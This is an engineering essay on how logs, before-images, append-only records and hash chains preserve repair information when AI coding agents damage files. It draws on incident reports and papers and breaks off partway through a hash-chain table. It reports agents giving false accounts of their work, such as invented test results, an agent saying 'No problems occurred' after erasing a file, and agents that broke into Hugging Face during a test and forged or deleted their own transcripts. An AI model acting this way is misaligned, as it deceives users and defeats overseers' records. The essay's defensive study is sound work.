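# Engineering patterns that preserve repair information in agent environments

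## What repair information is and how an agent's action destroys it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools to read and write files, run shell commands, query databases and send messages. The model produces only text, some of it structured as tool calls. A separate program, the harness, carries out each call and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next call. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI are widely used harnesses for programming work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions that run to hundreds of these rounds on the user's own machine, with the user's own privileges.

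An agent's environment is everything its tools can touch, and the state of the environment is the full set of its values at one moment, including every file, database row and setting. When an agent changes the state by mistake, someone has to diagnose and repair the damage, but the mistake may have erased the information needed to do so. Repair information is whatever must survive an action for someone to learn what changed, what was there before and which step caused the change. Database and filesystem engineers developed ways to keep it long before agents existed. They log a change before making it, take snapshots of storage, hide deleted data for a while before removing it, do dry runs of commands, and require a person to approve dangerous ones. Agents make the problem more pressing because they change a lot quickly and see little of what they have changed.

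### Outputs are not the state

The agent and its user see only the environment's outputs, not its whole state. These outputs are the text that a command prints, the exit status it returns (a number, with zero for success), and the contents of any files someone opens. An environment is partially observable when its outputs depend on its state but don't fully determine it, so two different states can produce the same outputs. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that builds a project containing a malicious dependency. The dependency's build script reads the user's SSH key (a login credential) and edits the shell configuration. The approval prompt shows an ordinary build command, and afterwards neither the user nor the agent knows that anything else happened.

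The same gap can occur without an attacker. A bug report for the note-taking program Obsidian, *CLI*, describes a move command that prints "Moved:" and exits with status zero, while the moved file disappears from the program's file explorer, file list and search until someone reloads it. In *Antigravity bug*, a user of Google's Antigravity coding tool reports a session whose output ended with every test passing. Six separate checks of the disk then found none of the claimed file changes. This single user's report is unverified, but it is consistent with what Zhong and colleagues found elsewhere, including an agent that reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

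An agent's own account cannot replace a missing record, because the agent cannot recover what never entered its context, the text of the session so far. In a Hacker News discussion that the site frontpage reproduces, one programmer objected that a model asked why it did something will only play out how a person might answer. Another replied, fairly, that the model can at least read its context, and much faster than a person can. But he added that he had known the context to omit whether a command had failed, or so much of a command's output that the rest was useless. Harnesses also shorten the context when a session grows long. Zhong and colleagues count 28 reports in which a user's instructions dropped out, and there is no obvious reason why the results of early tool calls should fare better.

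### Undoing and diagnosing

The definition above contains three questions: what changed, what was there before, and which step caused the change. It helps to separate them because different tasks depend on different answers.

Undoing damage requires the old state or a way to compute it. The cause hardly matters, because last night's backup restores a file no matter what ruined it. Diagnosing it requires the sequence of causes, meaning the commands that ran, their order, their arguments and what each returned. A user can restore yesterday's contents of a folder without learning why it emptied, and the same agent with the same instructions may then empty it again. A complete list of commands can show to the second when a file was lost without containing any of the file's contents. Knowing what changed helps with both undoing and diagnosing, because it shows the person doing the repair where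 to look and how far the damage extends.

### Why the result alone cannot bring back the old state

Some actions can be reversed by anyone who knows what the action was. Others cannot, and the difference comes down to counting.

We can treat an action as a function *f* that takes each possible earlier state to a later one. If *k* different earlier states all lead to the same later state *t*, then *t* alone does not show which of them came before it. Any recovery procedure that uses only *t* must give the same answer in all *k* cases, so it can be right in at most one.

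A record made when the action runs does help. To be sufficient, it must take a different value for each of the *k* earlier states. A record of *b* bits has 2^*b* possible values, so in the worst case *b* must be at least log₂ *k*, rounded up to a whole number. If some earlier states are much more likely than others, a good code lowers the average by using fewer bits for the likely states and more for the rest. Any code still needs at least *k* possible values, because with fewer, at least two earlier states would share the same value.

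If an agent overwrites a byte with zero, the byte could previously have held any of 256 values, so the record needed to restore it takes log₂ 256 = 8 bits, as many as the byte itself. If the person doing the repair already knows that the byte held a decimal digit, only ten earlier values are possible, and four bits are enough because log₂ 10 is about 3.32. Adding one to the byte, with 255 wrapping round to zero, leaves exactly one possible earlier value for each result. The record then needs log₂ 1 = 0 bits, because subtracting one restores the old byte.

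The second action still needs a record, because whoever reverses it has to know that the addition ran exactly once. If an agent repeated it after a timeout, subtracting one gives the wrong answer. So an action that needs no copy of the old value may still need a log entry. In the first case, the eight saved bits are enough to restore the byte, but they don't identify which program wrote the zero.

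The idea goes back to *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, a 1973 paper by Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM. Rolf Landauer had observed in 1961 that ordinary computers keep discarding information about their earlier states. Bennett showed that any computation can run reversibly if the machine records a history of its steps on an extra tape. When the machine has finished, it copies the answer and runs the computation backwards, which clears the history tape and leaves the original input beside the copied answer. Bennett and Landauer were interested in how much heat a computer must give off, but the construction also applies to repair. The machine can safely erase the history only because it has recovered the input. If a system keeps neither the old state nor enough history to rebuild it, no later improvement in the software will make reversal possible.

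### A hundred and twenty reports

In a hypothetical case, a team asks an agent to move 120 old reports, each 4 MB, into a folder named "archive". The agent's command to create the folder fails, but neither the agent nor anyone else notices. A loop then moves the reports one at a time to "archive". Since no folder of that name exists, the move command treats "archive" as a new file name, and each report overwrites the one before. Afterward, the agent deletes the 120 matching rows from a database and emails the team that the archive is complete.

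| Step | State afterwards | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Create the folder | Unchanged, with no folder | Nothing in storage; the error result, unless something saves it |
| Move report 1 | One file named "archive", holding report 1 | The report's old name, which the command still contains |
| Move reports 2 to 120 | One file named "archive", holding report 120 | The contents of reports 1 to 119, one with each move, and the other old names |
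| Delete the 120 rows | No database entries for the reports | Every value in the rows, and with them a list of what the archive ought to hold |
| Send the email | A false statement in the team's inboxes | Nothing in storage; probably some of the time in which someone might have noticed |

After the failed creation there is nothing to repair, and after the first move a single rename puts everything back. From the second move on, each pass through the loop destroys 4 MB, up to 119 × 4 = 476 MB. If nothing else constrains what the reports contained, then by the counting argument the record's worst-case size is also 476 MB. A list of the 120 move commands would take up perhaps ten kilobytes. It would supply all the old names and make the cause clear, especially if it included the failed first command, but it could not restore any of the lost contents. Checksums, short codes computed from a file's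 contents, could not restore them either, but someone who found an old copy on a laptop could use a checksum to confirm that it was the right version. The overwritten bytes may stay on the disk for a while after the filesystem releases their space, and forensic tools can sometimes retrieve them, but no file name leads to them any more and the next write may land on them.

The outputs may not show any of this. All 120 moves can return status zero, and a bare directory listing prints only "archive", as it would if the folder existed and held everything.

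The `mv` command does behave this way, at least on Linux. One participant in the Hacker News thread tried to move several files at once to a missing destination, and `mv` returned an error. Another tried a single file, and `mv` renamed it with no error and returned zero. A loop that moves one file at a time therefore never triggers the check that would have stopped a bulk move. Writing the destination with a trailing slash, "archive/", would have made all 120 moves fail with an error.

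The forum post *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)* describes a case very close to the example. A Cursor user asked the agent to rename several hundred image files. The agent's loop took part of each new name from a variable that exists in the bash shell, but the machine was running zsh, where the variable was empty. Every file received the same name, so about 883 images became a single file of roughly 50 KB. Some 250 others in the same folder, which the agent had been told to leave alone, were untouched.

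### The Gemini CLI incident of July 2025

The facts of the best-known case of this kind are harder to establish. Anuraag Gupta, whom Slashdot describes as a product lead at the security firm Cyware and not a developer, was trying out Google's Gemini CLI. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the event to 21 July. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files into another, "anuraag_xyz project". According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the agent noted that it could not rename a folder from inside, proposed to create a new folder and move the files there, and carried on after the creation had failed. Gupta could not find the new folder on his desktop. He asked the agent to reverse the moves, but that failed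 too. In its closing message, the model attributed the problem to a creation command that had "likely failed silently" and added that the limits of its environment kept it from searching outside the project folder. Its explanation was a guess, because it had no means of inspecting the state it described.

Gupta's explanation is that the Windows `move` command renamed each file in turn to the name of the missing folder, so each file overwrote the previous one until only one was left. WinBuzzer repeats this as fact, but Gupta was more careful. In passages that readers quoted in the Hacker News thread, he says he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows tool, had written the analysis with the help of AI, and would like experts to check it.

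Several did, and they disagreed with him and with each other. One said that `move`, given several files and a single destination name that doesn't exist, stops with an error. Another said that it creates the folder. They can't both be right unless the behaviour varies with the circumstances. A third objection is harder to answer because it comes from the session itself. If Gupta's explanation were right, a file with the folder's name should have remained on the desktop, but the command output shows none. The user's account is reasonably good evidence that the files were lost, but how they were lost is still open. The incident's outward course resembles that of the 120 reports, with a failed creation that nobody caught, confident moves and an attempt at reversal that came too late. It is poor evidence of overwriting, which the Cursor report matches more closely.

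The AI Incident Database links to what it calls a purported record of the full PowerShell conversation. Readers still could not agree on what had happened to the files, largely as one would expect from a record of outputs. A listing of both folders after each command would probably have settled the question quickly.

### What 290 public reports add

Zhong and colleagues made the first systematic collection of reports of agents misusing files, and later built YoloFS, a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes separate for review. They gathered 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026: 205 GitHub issues, 31 social media posts, 25 posts on product forums, 18 blog posts and 11 entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had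 explicitly asked for the destructive action.

They then sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone had demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated impact. They first worked through 100 reports by hand to settle on definitions. An agent then labelled all 290, which let them check their own work on the first 100, and they reviewed its output by hand and revised the definitions as they went. The labels therefore depend partly on the judgement of an agent, the kind of system under study, though people checked its work.

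The impact figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits. Each percentage excludes reports where the relevant fact is unknown, so the denominator varies between figures.

Writes made up 44% of the harmful operations, deletions 39%, and leaked secrets 17%. The counting argument applies to the writes and deletions but not to the leaks, which leave the stored data unchanged and can't be undone by restoring a saved copy. Some writes cut files to zero bytes or replaced source code with placeholders. Others replaced real content with generated data, which is arguably the worst of these for the person doing the repair, because the file is still there and looks plausible. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42% of cases, so a record that covers only the project would have missed a good part of it.

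In 68% of the cases with a known reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised. In the remaining 11% it gave a false account, with invented test results in one case and invented recovery steps in another. An agent that carries on unaware adds more changes to the damaged state, and one that invents recovery steps misleads the user, so neither agent's transcript is safe to use as the only record.

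In 40% of the cases with known recoverability, the damage could not be fully repaired (23% total loss, 17% partial loss). Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy. The easy cases include files that a single Git command could restore. The laborious ones include restoring from backups, and the unrecoverable ones include personal files without a backup and work not yet committed to Git. These examples suggest that recovery depended mostly on whether a copy of the old state survived somewhere the agent's action didn't affect, and much less on how bad the mistake was.

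The causes overlap. The researchers found the model at fault in 168 of the 290 reports, the harness in 218 and the user's review in 105. In 52 of the harness reports, command filters checked the text of a command but missed its effects. In 31 of the review reports, approval prompts told the user too little about those effects. In 27 of the reports of model error, as with the 120 reports, the model had the right aim but botched the command. In one of them, an attempt to delete a file named "~" deleted the user's home directory, because the shell reads "~" as shorthand for that directory. Other agents deleted files they had been told to archive.

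These numbers do not give the chance that a given session or command does harm, because public reports do not show how many sessions ran without incident. The harnesses have millions of users, so 158 confirmed incidents over two years could reflect a very low rate of harm, or a much higher rate if most incidents go unreported. The 97 reports on Claude Code also do not show that it is more dangerous than Copilot, which has 28. The difference may reflect the number of users, the kind of work they do, or how readily they file a public issue.

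Uneven reporting also distorts the percentages. Someone who loses a file and gets it back a minute later has little reason to write about it, so the 40% probably overstates how often harm is permanent. Undiscovered damage goes unreported, which has the opposite effect. The study found that 83% of users noticed the harm at once, but users generally have to notice harm before they can report it, and the 8% of cases in which the victim never knew came from security researchers. The study is safest to use as evidence of which failures occur, rather than of their exact rates. It shows overwriting, deletion, unaware agents and permanent loss across many harnesses, often enough for 290 separate reports to become public in a little over two years.

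## Write-ahead logs that save the old value before a change

A machine can lose power halfway through a change. Database engineers guard against this with a write-ahead log, which records each change in durable storage before the change itself is written there. The record can include a before-image, a copy of the value from before the change. If a harness kept such a log for its agent's tool calls, it could restore each of the 119 overwritten reports. The overhead depends largely on how the harness makes the copies.

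### Why the log comes first

When a program writes to a file, the write call usually returns as soon as the operating system has copied the data into memory. The data reach the disk later, and not always in the order they were written. If the data must be on disk before the program continues, the program has to request a flush from the operating system and wait until the device confirms it.

Suppose a program changes an account balance from 70 to 50. If the new balance reaches the disk but the power fails before the log record of the old one does, nothing on the disk shows that the balance was 70. If the log record is written first and the power fails before the balance changes on disk, recovery harmlessly writes 70 over 70.

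*ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) requires a database system to put at least the undo part of a change's log record on stable storage before overwriting the old value on disk. A second rule protects the new value. A transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all, and it may not commit, or become final, until the log records needed to redo its changes are on stable storage.

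The power can also fail halfway through writing the log record. *Aeon* (2026), a memory store for agents, gives every record a length and a checksum, forces the record to disk, and only then applies the change in memory. During recovery, it discards any record whose checksum doesn't match. The write-ahead rule makes this safe, because an incomplete record means the change had not begun.

### ARIES step by step

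ARIES is a recovery method from IBM, and Db2, Microsoft SQL Server and many other databases use it or a descendant. A database stores its rows in fixed-size blocks called pages. It reads pages into memory, changes them there and writes them back later. ARIES lets the database write a page to disk before the transaction that changed it commits, or commit the transaction before writing the page. This saves a lot of waiting, but after a crash the disk may contain changes from uncommitted transactions and lack changes from committed ones.

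Every log record has a log sequence number, and later records have higher numbers. Each page stores the number of the last record that changed it, so comparing that number with a given record's number shows whether the page already includes that record's change. Each record also identifies its transaction and points back to that transaction's previous record.

A log can record a change as a pair of images, the value before and the value after, or as an operation, such as "add 5 to field 3". Operations take less space and let several unfinished transactions adjust the same field, but nobody can safely reverse an addition without knowing whether it ran. The sequence number on the page resolves this problem, which also arose with the byte that an agent might have incremented twice.

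Here is a small invented log with two transactions, T1 and T2:

| Number | Transaction | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | T1 | Page A, field 1: 7 becomes 8 |
| 20 | T2 | Page B, field 1: 3 becomes 5 |
| 30 | T1 | Commit |
| 40 | T2 | Page A, field 2: 1 becomes 2 |

The machine crashes just after record 40 reaches the disk. At that point, the disk has page B with change 20 but still has page A from before change 10. When the database restarts, ARIES reads the log in three passes.

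The ARIES analysis pass reads the log forward from the last checkpoint, a periodic note of which transactions were running and which changed pages had not yet been written to disk. The pass finds that T2 never committed, that pages A and B may be out of date on disk, and that record 10 holds the earliest change that might be missing there.

The redo pass goes forward from record 10. Page A has a number below 10, so ARIES applies the change. Page B already has the number 20, so ARIES skips record 20. It then applies record 40, even though T2 never committed and the change must later be undone. Mohan and colleagues call this repeating history. It returns the database to its exact state at the moment of the crash, so the undo pass doesn't have to check which of T2's changes had reached the disk.

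In the undo pass, ARIES works backwards through T2. It sets field 2 of page A back to 1, then field 1 of page B back to 3. For each reversal it writes a compensation log record that describes the reversal and points to the next record to undo. After reversing record 40, it writes record 50, which points to record 20. If the machine then crashes again, the next restart reapplies record 50 where necessary and continues from record 20. ARIES never reverses record 40 a second time and never reverses a compensation record, so repeated crashes don't lengthen the work without limit. Some earlier systems, including DB2 at the time, could undo the same change several times and even undo their own compensations. Mohan and colleagues report that this had caused customers severe problems.

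This protects against crashes and cancelled transactions. If T1 had been an agent's mistaken deletion, the redo pass would have reapplied the deletion, because T1 had committed. The old value would stay in the log until someone discarded the record, but none of the three passes would restore it.

### Three records for a tool call

*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) explains why the database method doesn't carry over directly to agents. A database can describe a transaction as a set of reads and writes on known items, and can undo each one. An agent can run arbitrary code, which comes with no list of what it will change and no way to undo it. The rule of writing to the log before making the change still applies, but someone has to supply the list and the way to undo the changes.

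Before a tool call, the harness writes an intent record with the tool's name, its arguments, the working folder and the time. It then saves a before-image of everything the call is about to change. If the call will create something, the before-image is a note that nothing was there, and undoing the call means deleting what it created. The harness forces both records to disk before running the call. Afterward, it writes an outcome record with the exit status, the output and preferably a check of the resulting state, since the exit status alone would not have shown that the reports were overwritten.

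Several recent harnesses apply the part of this pattern that records intent before acting. LogAct appends each intended action to a durable log before executing it. *L3M* (2026) describes a runtime in which a single process stores its records before anything they authorise leaves that process, and only then starts the model call or tool. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) lists thirty design decisions, including logging side effects before they run, and found that the desktop harness Crewroom met this requirement. Joshi built Crewroom and graded it alone, so this is modest evidence.

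What someone can conclude after a crash depends on which records reached the disk:

| Moment of the crash | Records on disk | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| After the intent record | Intent | The action never started, so the harness can issue the call again |
| After the before-image, before the action starts | Intent, before-image | The outcome is unknown |
| During the action, or after it but before the outcome record | Intent, before-image | The outcome is unknown |
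| After the outcome record | Intent, before-image, outcome | The action ended, its result is on record, and the before-image allows an undo |

The cases in the middle two rows produce the same log. A recovery program that reads only the log can't distinguish an action that never began from one that finished just before the crash. Adding more records can't fully solve this, because the machine can always fail between an outside effect and the record of it. ARIES avoids the problem by writing each page and its sequence number to disk together, but a mail server or an ordinary file has no such number.

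A before-image often lets the harness recover without knowing whether an interrupted action finished. If the file still matches its before-image, the harness can run the call again, at least as far as that file is concerned. If the file differs, the harness can restore the before-image and start over, whether the action was half done or complete. But the difference may also come from a colleague's edit after the crash, which restoring the file would destroy. A harness can also crash while the command it started keeps running, so recovery has to stop that command before comparing the file with its before-image.

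When the before-image isn't enough to decide how to recover, the cautious policy is to run each action at most once. In LogAct, the component that carries out actions doesn't repeat its last action after a restart. It reports the restart, and the model then proposes steps to inspect the environment and decide what to redo or reverse. Balakrishnan and colleagues tried this on a task that computed a checksum for each of about 2,000 folders. They repeated the task until one run exceeded its time limit, and killed that run after 1,184 folders. A recovery agent read the logged intentions and counted the lines in the output file. It spent about half a minute finding out where the work had stopped and why it was slow, then completed the remaining 816 folders in 0.36 seconds with better code.

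This is a single run of a favourable task. Each finished folder had left a line in the output and the agent had destroyed nothing, so inspecting the environment was enough. The same inspection after the 120 moves would find one 4 MB file. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to guarantee a clean state when recovery relies on a model's judgement.

Even without a crash, a before-image can be out of date if another program changes the file between the copy and the action. ARIES briefly locks the page while it makes the change and writes the log record. A harness seldom has an equivalent lock on files that a person, a build process or a second agent can also edit.

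### The log of the 120 reports

Suppose the harness in the running example treats each move as a separate tool call and keeps this three-part log. It would look like this:

| Records | Intent | Before-image | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Create folder "archive" | Nothing named "archive" exists | Failed, with the error message |
| 4–6 | Move report 1 to "archive" | Nothing named "archive" exists | Status 0; "archive" is a 4 MB file |
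| 7–9 | Move report 2 to "archive" | "archive" is a file; contents of report 1 | Status 0; "archive" is a 4 MB file |
| 10–363 | Move reports 3 to 120 to "archive" | For each move, the contents of the report before it | Status 0 each time |
| 364–366 | Delete 120 database rows | All values in the 120 rows | 120 rows deleted |
| 367–368 | Email the team | None possible | Sent |

Record 3 shows the cause, and the first damage appears as early as record 8. The log wouldn't have stopped the loop by itself, because a person or program has to read it first.

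A recovery program undoes the damage in reverse order, starting with the last change. It can't recall the email, which needs a different remedy. It reinserts the 120 rows. For move 120, it renames "archive" back to report 120 and then writes the saved contents of report 119 to "archive". For move 119, it renames that file to report 119 and brings back report 118 the same way. It continues until every report has its old name and no file named "archive" remains. If one before-image is unreadable, the program loses that report but can still restore the others, since each image is complete in itself. Logs that need every record in sequence are more fragile. *Design and Reliability of a User Space Write-Ahead Log in Rust* (2025) warns that one altered record can hinder recovery or make it impossible.

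The recovery program also needs something like the compensation records of ARIES. Suppose it undoes move 120, crashes, and starts again from the end of the log. "Archive" now holds report 119. The program renames it to report 120, which overwrites the real report 120. That is the only report the log has no copy of, because the loop never overwrote it. The program could prevent this by recording that the undo of move 120 is complete, or by sending every undo step through the same logged route as the original calls, with its own before-image.

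Agents often write such a loop as a single shell command, so the harness receives one call instead of 120. Because "archive" doesn't exist when that call begins, a harness that checks only the destination would save nothing and lose the same 119 reports. To prevent this, it would also have to save the source files, which total 480 MB.

### Copying the old files or keeping them

The log above holds 476 MB of before-images. The obvious way to make them is to copy each file into the log before the next move. On a disk that writes 500 MB per second, the writing alone takes about one second.

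A harness can avoid nearly all of that by keeping the old file and logging only a reference to it. On Linux and similar systems, the same file contents can have several names, called hard links. Before move 2, the harness gives the file at "archive" a second name in a holding folder. When the move replaces "archive", the old contents remain available under the second name. The log entry takes perhaps a hundred bytes. For a loop inside a single shell command, the harness could link all 120 source files beforehand with almost no overhead.

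Both methods use the same space in the end, 476 MB for the old reports and 4 MB for the last one, but they differ in how much they write to disk. ARIES, by Mohan and colleagues, similarly reduces writing when a transaction deletes a file. It postpones the erasure until the transaction is certain to commit, instead of logging the file's whole contents.

References have weaknesses that copies don't share. If a program edits a hard-linked file in place instead of replacing it, the saved version changes too. A copy can be stored on another machine, but a hard link must stay on the same filesystem as the original. The link and the original are therefore in the same failure domain, meaning that one fault or one call can destroy both.

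### CoAgent and OpenDev

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use before-images in *CoAgent*, a system that lets several agents work on the same files or servers at once. The system sometimes has to undo a change because another agent's change should have come first, so it needs an inverse for every write it might revoke. They point out that constructing an inverse after the write is often impossible. For example, once a command has dropped a database, the information needed to rebuild it is gone.

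CoAgent splits every tool that writes into three parts. The prepare part runs immediately before the action and saves to a temporary folder whatever the reverse part will need. For a dropped database, this is a dump of the table definitions and rows. The exec part makes the change. The reverse part is a self-contained script that the framework can run later to restore the earlier state. Tools that can't be reversed, such as one that sends mail, are marked and have to wait.

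Writing three parts for every tool would be tedious for a human programmer, so a second agent, the ToolSmith, does it. The ToolSmith may read the target system but not change it. Lyu and colleagues started it with an empty library and gave it 71 maintenance tasks on a live server cluster. It built 25 tools, half of them within the first 13 tasks. All 12 tools that write have an executable reverse. The ToolSmith's time per task fell from 37 seconds in the first half of the run to 16 in the second. Agents with these tools solved 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with an ordinary shell. According to Lyu and colleagues, the list of tools helped by serving as a checklist of things to examine. The ability to undo changes did not produce the gain.

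An executable reverse can still restore less than it should if the tool's author overlooked something that the action changes. But the reverse scripts were useful in a separate set of trials with conventional locking, where deadlocks occurred an average of 0.81 times per trial. Each time, the framework used the scripts to unwind one of the two agents.

OpenDev, an open-source coding agent for the terminal, has a simpler design. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a log of every file operation in which the agent creates, modifies or deletes a file through its file tools. Each record contains the type of operation, the path, the time, an identifier and the file's previous content. The undo command reverses the latest recorded operation, deleting a created file or restoring the previous content of a modified or deleted one, so the user doesn't need to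 know Git.

Undo relies on a list in memory that holds the last 50 operations. OpenDev also tries to write each record to a file on disk, but if that write fails, the program notes the failure and the agent carries on. This departs from the write-ahead rule, which would make each edit wait until its record was safely on disk. The choice is defensible for a tool that people use to undo a bad edit a minute later, since few of them would want a full disk partition to halt their work. However, a crash may leave a changed file with no saved copy of the old version.

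Bui justifies the limit of 50 by observing that users rarely need to go back further than the last dozen or so operations. This reasoning suits a person who reviews edits one at a time better than it suits a loop. If OpenDev recorded each of the 120 moves as one operation, the list would hold only moves 71 to 120 at the end. Undoing them all would recover reports 70 to 120, with report 70 still under the name "archive". Recovering reports 1 to 69 (276 MB) would depend on the best-effort file. If the loop ran in the shell, the operation log would contain none of the moves, which is one reason OpenDev also takes snapshots of the project folder.

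### What the log costs

Every forced write makes the program wait for the device. The harness can force the intent and the before-image together and let the outcome record reach the disk later. If a crash destroys that record, the outcome becomes unknown, but the old value is still safe. If a forced write takes 5 milliseconds, two for each of the 120 moves add 1.2 seconds. That hardly matters if each move waits for a model call, but in a loop that otherwise renames files in microseconds, it would account for nearly all the running time.

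Balakrishnan and colleagues measured how much space and time it took to log every step of an agent that wrote, compiled and ran a small program. In 30 seconds the log grew to about 80 KB, of which 70 KB was the harness's standing instructions to the model. Most of the running time was spent waiting for the model, even when the log was on a database spread over distant locations. These figures are encouraging for intent and outcome records but have little bearing on before-images, because LogAct doesn't save any and the test program overwrote nothing of value. The before-images of the 120 reports would take up about 6,000 times as much space as the entire log.

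An untrimmed log keeps growing, and recovery by replay gets slower as it grows. Databases handle both problems by taking checkpoints and discarding records that a newer full copy has made unnecessary. A harness can do the same, but discarding before-images shortens the period in which someone can undo a mistake.

The inverses also cost money. In CoAgent's run on the server cluster, the ToolSmith accounted for $0.22 of the $0.64 total, though that total was still below the shell agent's $0.75. These figures come from one inexpensive model and one kind of system. A company with hundreds of internal tools would also have to test the inverses and revise them whenever the tools changed.

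### Where old values still get lost

A complete list of commands doesn't save the old values, so it can't replace a write-ahead log. Running the 120 moves again from such a list would reproduce the same loss. L3M's log can rebuild everything the model saw, which helps with diagnosis, but a record of a conversation about a file doesn't include the file itself. *AgentRewind* (2026) keeps its record of commands separate from its saved files. It records the arguments, result and any error for each tool call, and restores the workspace by retrieving files from a saved commit instead of running the commands again. It restores only the paths it tracks.

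When a change bypasses the log, its old value is not saved. A harness may save the file that a tool names in its arguments but miss other files that a build script changes. A log limited to the project folder would also miss the harm that Zhong and colleagues often found outside it. CoAgent addresses this by denying its working agents a free shell and allowing only tools that declare what they read and write. This prevents agents within the system from bypassing the log, but people and other programs can still change the same servers directly. An agent with write access to the log can also damage it, and saving the old value before each change does not prevent that.

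The last difficulty is that the saved values may be deleted before anyone needs them. CoAgent clears its temporary folder when the agent's session commits. This suits its purpose, since it never needs to reorder the agent's writes after that point. In the running example, the agent treats the task as successful, so it would commit at about the time it sends the email. If a colleague opens "archive" three weeks later and finds only one report, the before-images of the other 119 will already have been deleted.

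## Append-only records that the agent cannot rewrite

A write-ahead log only has to last until the data it protects are safe, so its owner can trim it as work goes on. An append-only log is for people who may need it much later, so programs can add entries but nobody can alter or remove them. With such a log, the colleague who opens "archive" three weeks later could still read that the command to create the folder had failed.

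### Computing the current state from the history

In event sourcing, a design that predates AI agents, the log is the primary data. Each entry describes one change, and a program computes the ordinary database table by applying the entries in order. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes an agent system built this way, in which replaying the log always gives the same state. The entries must therefore contain the results of model and tool calls, because repeating a call during replay might return something different or send a second email.

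Suppose the team in the running example keeps its report database like this. One of the 120 rows might have the following history:

| Entry | Event | Row for report 17 after replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A clerk adds the row: title "Spring audit", owner Mara | "Spring audit", Mara |
| 2 | Mara changes the owner to Jon | "Spring audit", Jon |
| 3 | The agent deletes the row | No row |
| 4 | An administrator restores the row as it stood after entry 2 | "Spring audit", Jon |

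No entry stores a copy of the data from before a change, but replaying the history through entry 2 recovers the deleted values. Entry 4 corrects the mistake without hiding it. If someone listed the reports after entry 3 but before entry 4, the history shows why report 17 is missing from that list.

An agent with direct access to the table could delete rows without adding anything to the history. The program could then restore all 120 rows from the history, but no entry would show who had deleted them. It also couldn't restore the reports themselves unless the history included their contents.

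Many systems shorten replay by periodically saving a snapshot of the computed state and applying only the log entries after it. For agents, the replay delay is usually small. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes a toolkit that logs every agent interaction as an event, and reports that storing an event takes less than a millisecond and recovering from a crash takes less than 20 milliseconds.

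### ChronoMem and an agent's memory

Many agents store facts from earlier sessions in a long-term memory. After the 120 moves, the agent might remember that the old reports are in the archive folder and repeat this to anyone who asks. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that users can return to an earlier state. Each time the agent writes to memory, ChronoMem appends an event to a log, saves a snapshot of the whole memory as a new version, and moves a pointer to that version. To roll back, it loads an old snapshot and moves the pointer there. The user can name a version or describe it in ordinary words. If the user describes it, ChronoMem searches short descriptions of the versions by keyword and by meaning, and a ranking model chooses among the best matches.

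Su and colleagues tested ChronoMem by giving agents a complete series of conversations, asking for a rollback, and then asking questions that the agents had to answer as if the later conversations had never happened. On the LoCoMo benchmark, a Llama-3.1-8B agent using ChronoMem had an F1 score (a measure of how closely answers match the correct ones) of 36.1%. An agent that only retrieved relevant passages scored 28.9%, and one that received the full history with an instruction to ignore the later part scored 19.3%. On MemoryAgentBench, the corresponding accuracies were 53.8%, 35.5% and 21.3%. Removing the later information evidently works better than asking a model to ignore it.

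Finding the right version was harder. On LoCoMo, ChronoMem's first choice was exactly right in 20.5% of cases. It did better on MemoryAgentBench, but the paper reports 33.4% in its table and 39.4% in its text. The agents may still have answered many questions correctly because neighbouring versions share most of their facts. For repairs, it is safer to give an explicit version number.

ChronoMem also deletes all later versions after a rollback. Those versions show what the agent remembered when it made its mistake, which someone needs to know to diagnose it. The published rollback procedure doesn't remove the underlying events, so replay might still recover the deleted versions. It would be simpler to keep them and add the old contents as a new version, as entry 4 did for the deleted row.

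### Separate writers and write-once storage

Some agents have tried to falsify their own records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had looked for ways to forge, edit or delete their transcripts. They wrongly believed that the test's scorer would read the transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers. They found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such forgeries. All the forgeries METR found were small experiments.

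If the agent's account can write to the log file, the log is append-only by convention at best. The usual remedy is a separate process, with its own account, that accepts new entries but has no command for changing old ones. *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a system in which agents output only structured intentions, and a separate program checks them and appends the events. *L3M* similarly allows only one process to append, and every other part of the system sends messages to that process's queue. This separation works only if the operating system enforces it, because an agent with an unrestricted shell may be able to open the log file directly.

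Write-once storage adds protection against someone who takes over the writer's account. Once the storage service accepts new data, it prevents any account from changing or deleting the data until a set date. It can't protect an entry before it is stored, and it also preserves false entries.

### A three-entry hash chain

A hash function turns data of any length into a short digest. In a hash chain, each entry's digest depends on both the entry and the previous digest, so a change to one entry affects every digest after it.

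Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to compute by hand. The toy function below gives each entry a numerical code, adds seven times the previous digest, and keeps the last three digits of the sum.

| Entry | Code | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Create folder: failed | 412 | 7 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| 2. Move report 1: status 0 | 305 | 7 × 412 + 305 = 3189 | 189 |
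| 3. Move report 2: status 0 | 871 | 7 × 189 + 871 = 2194 | 194 |

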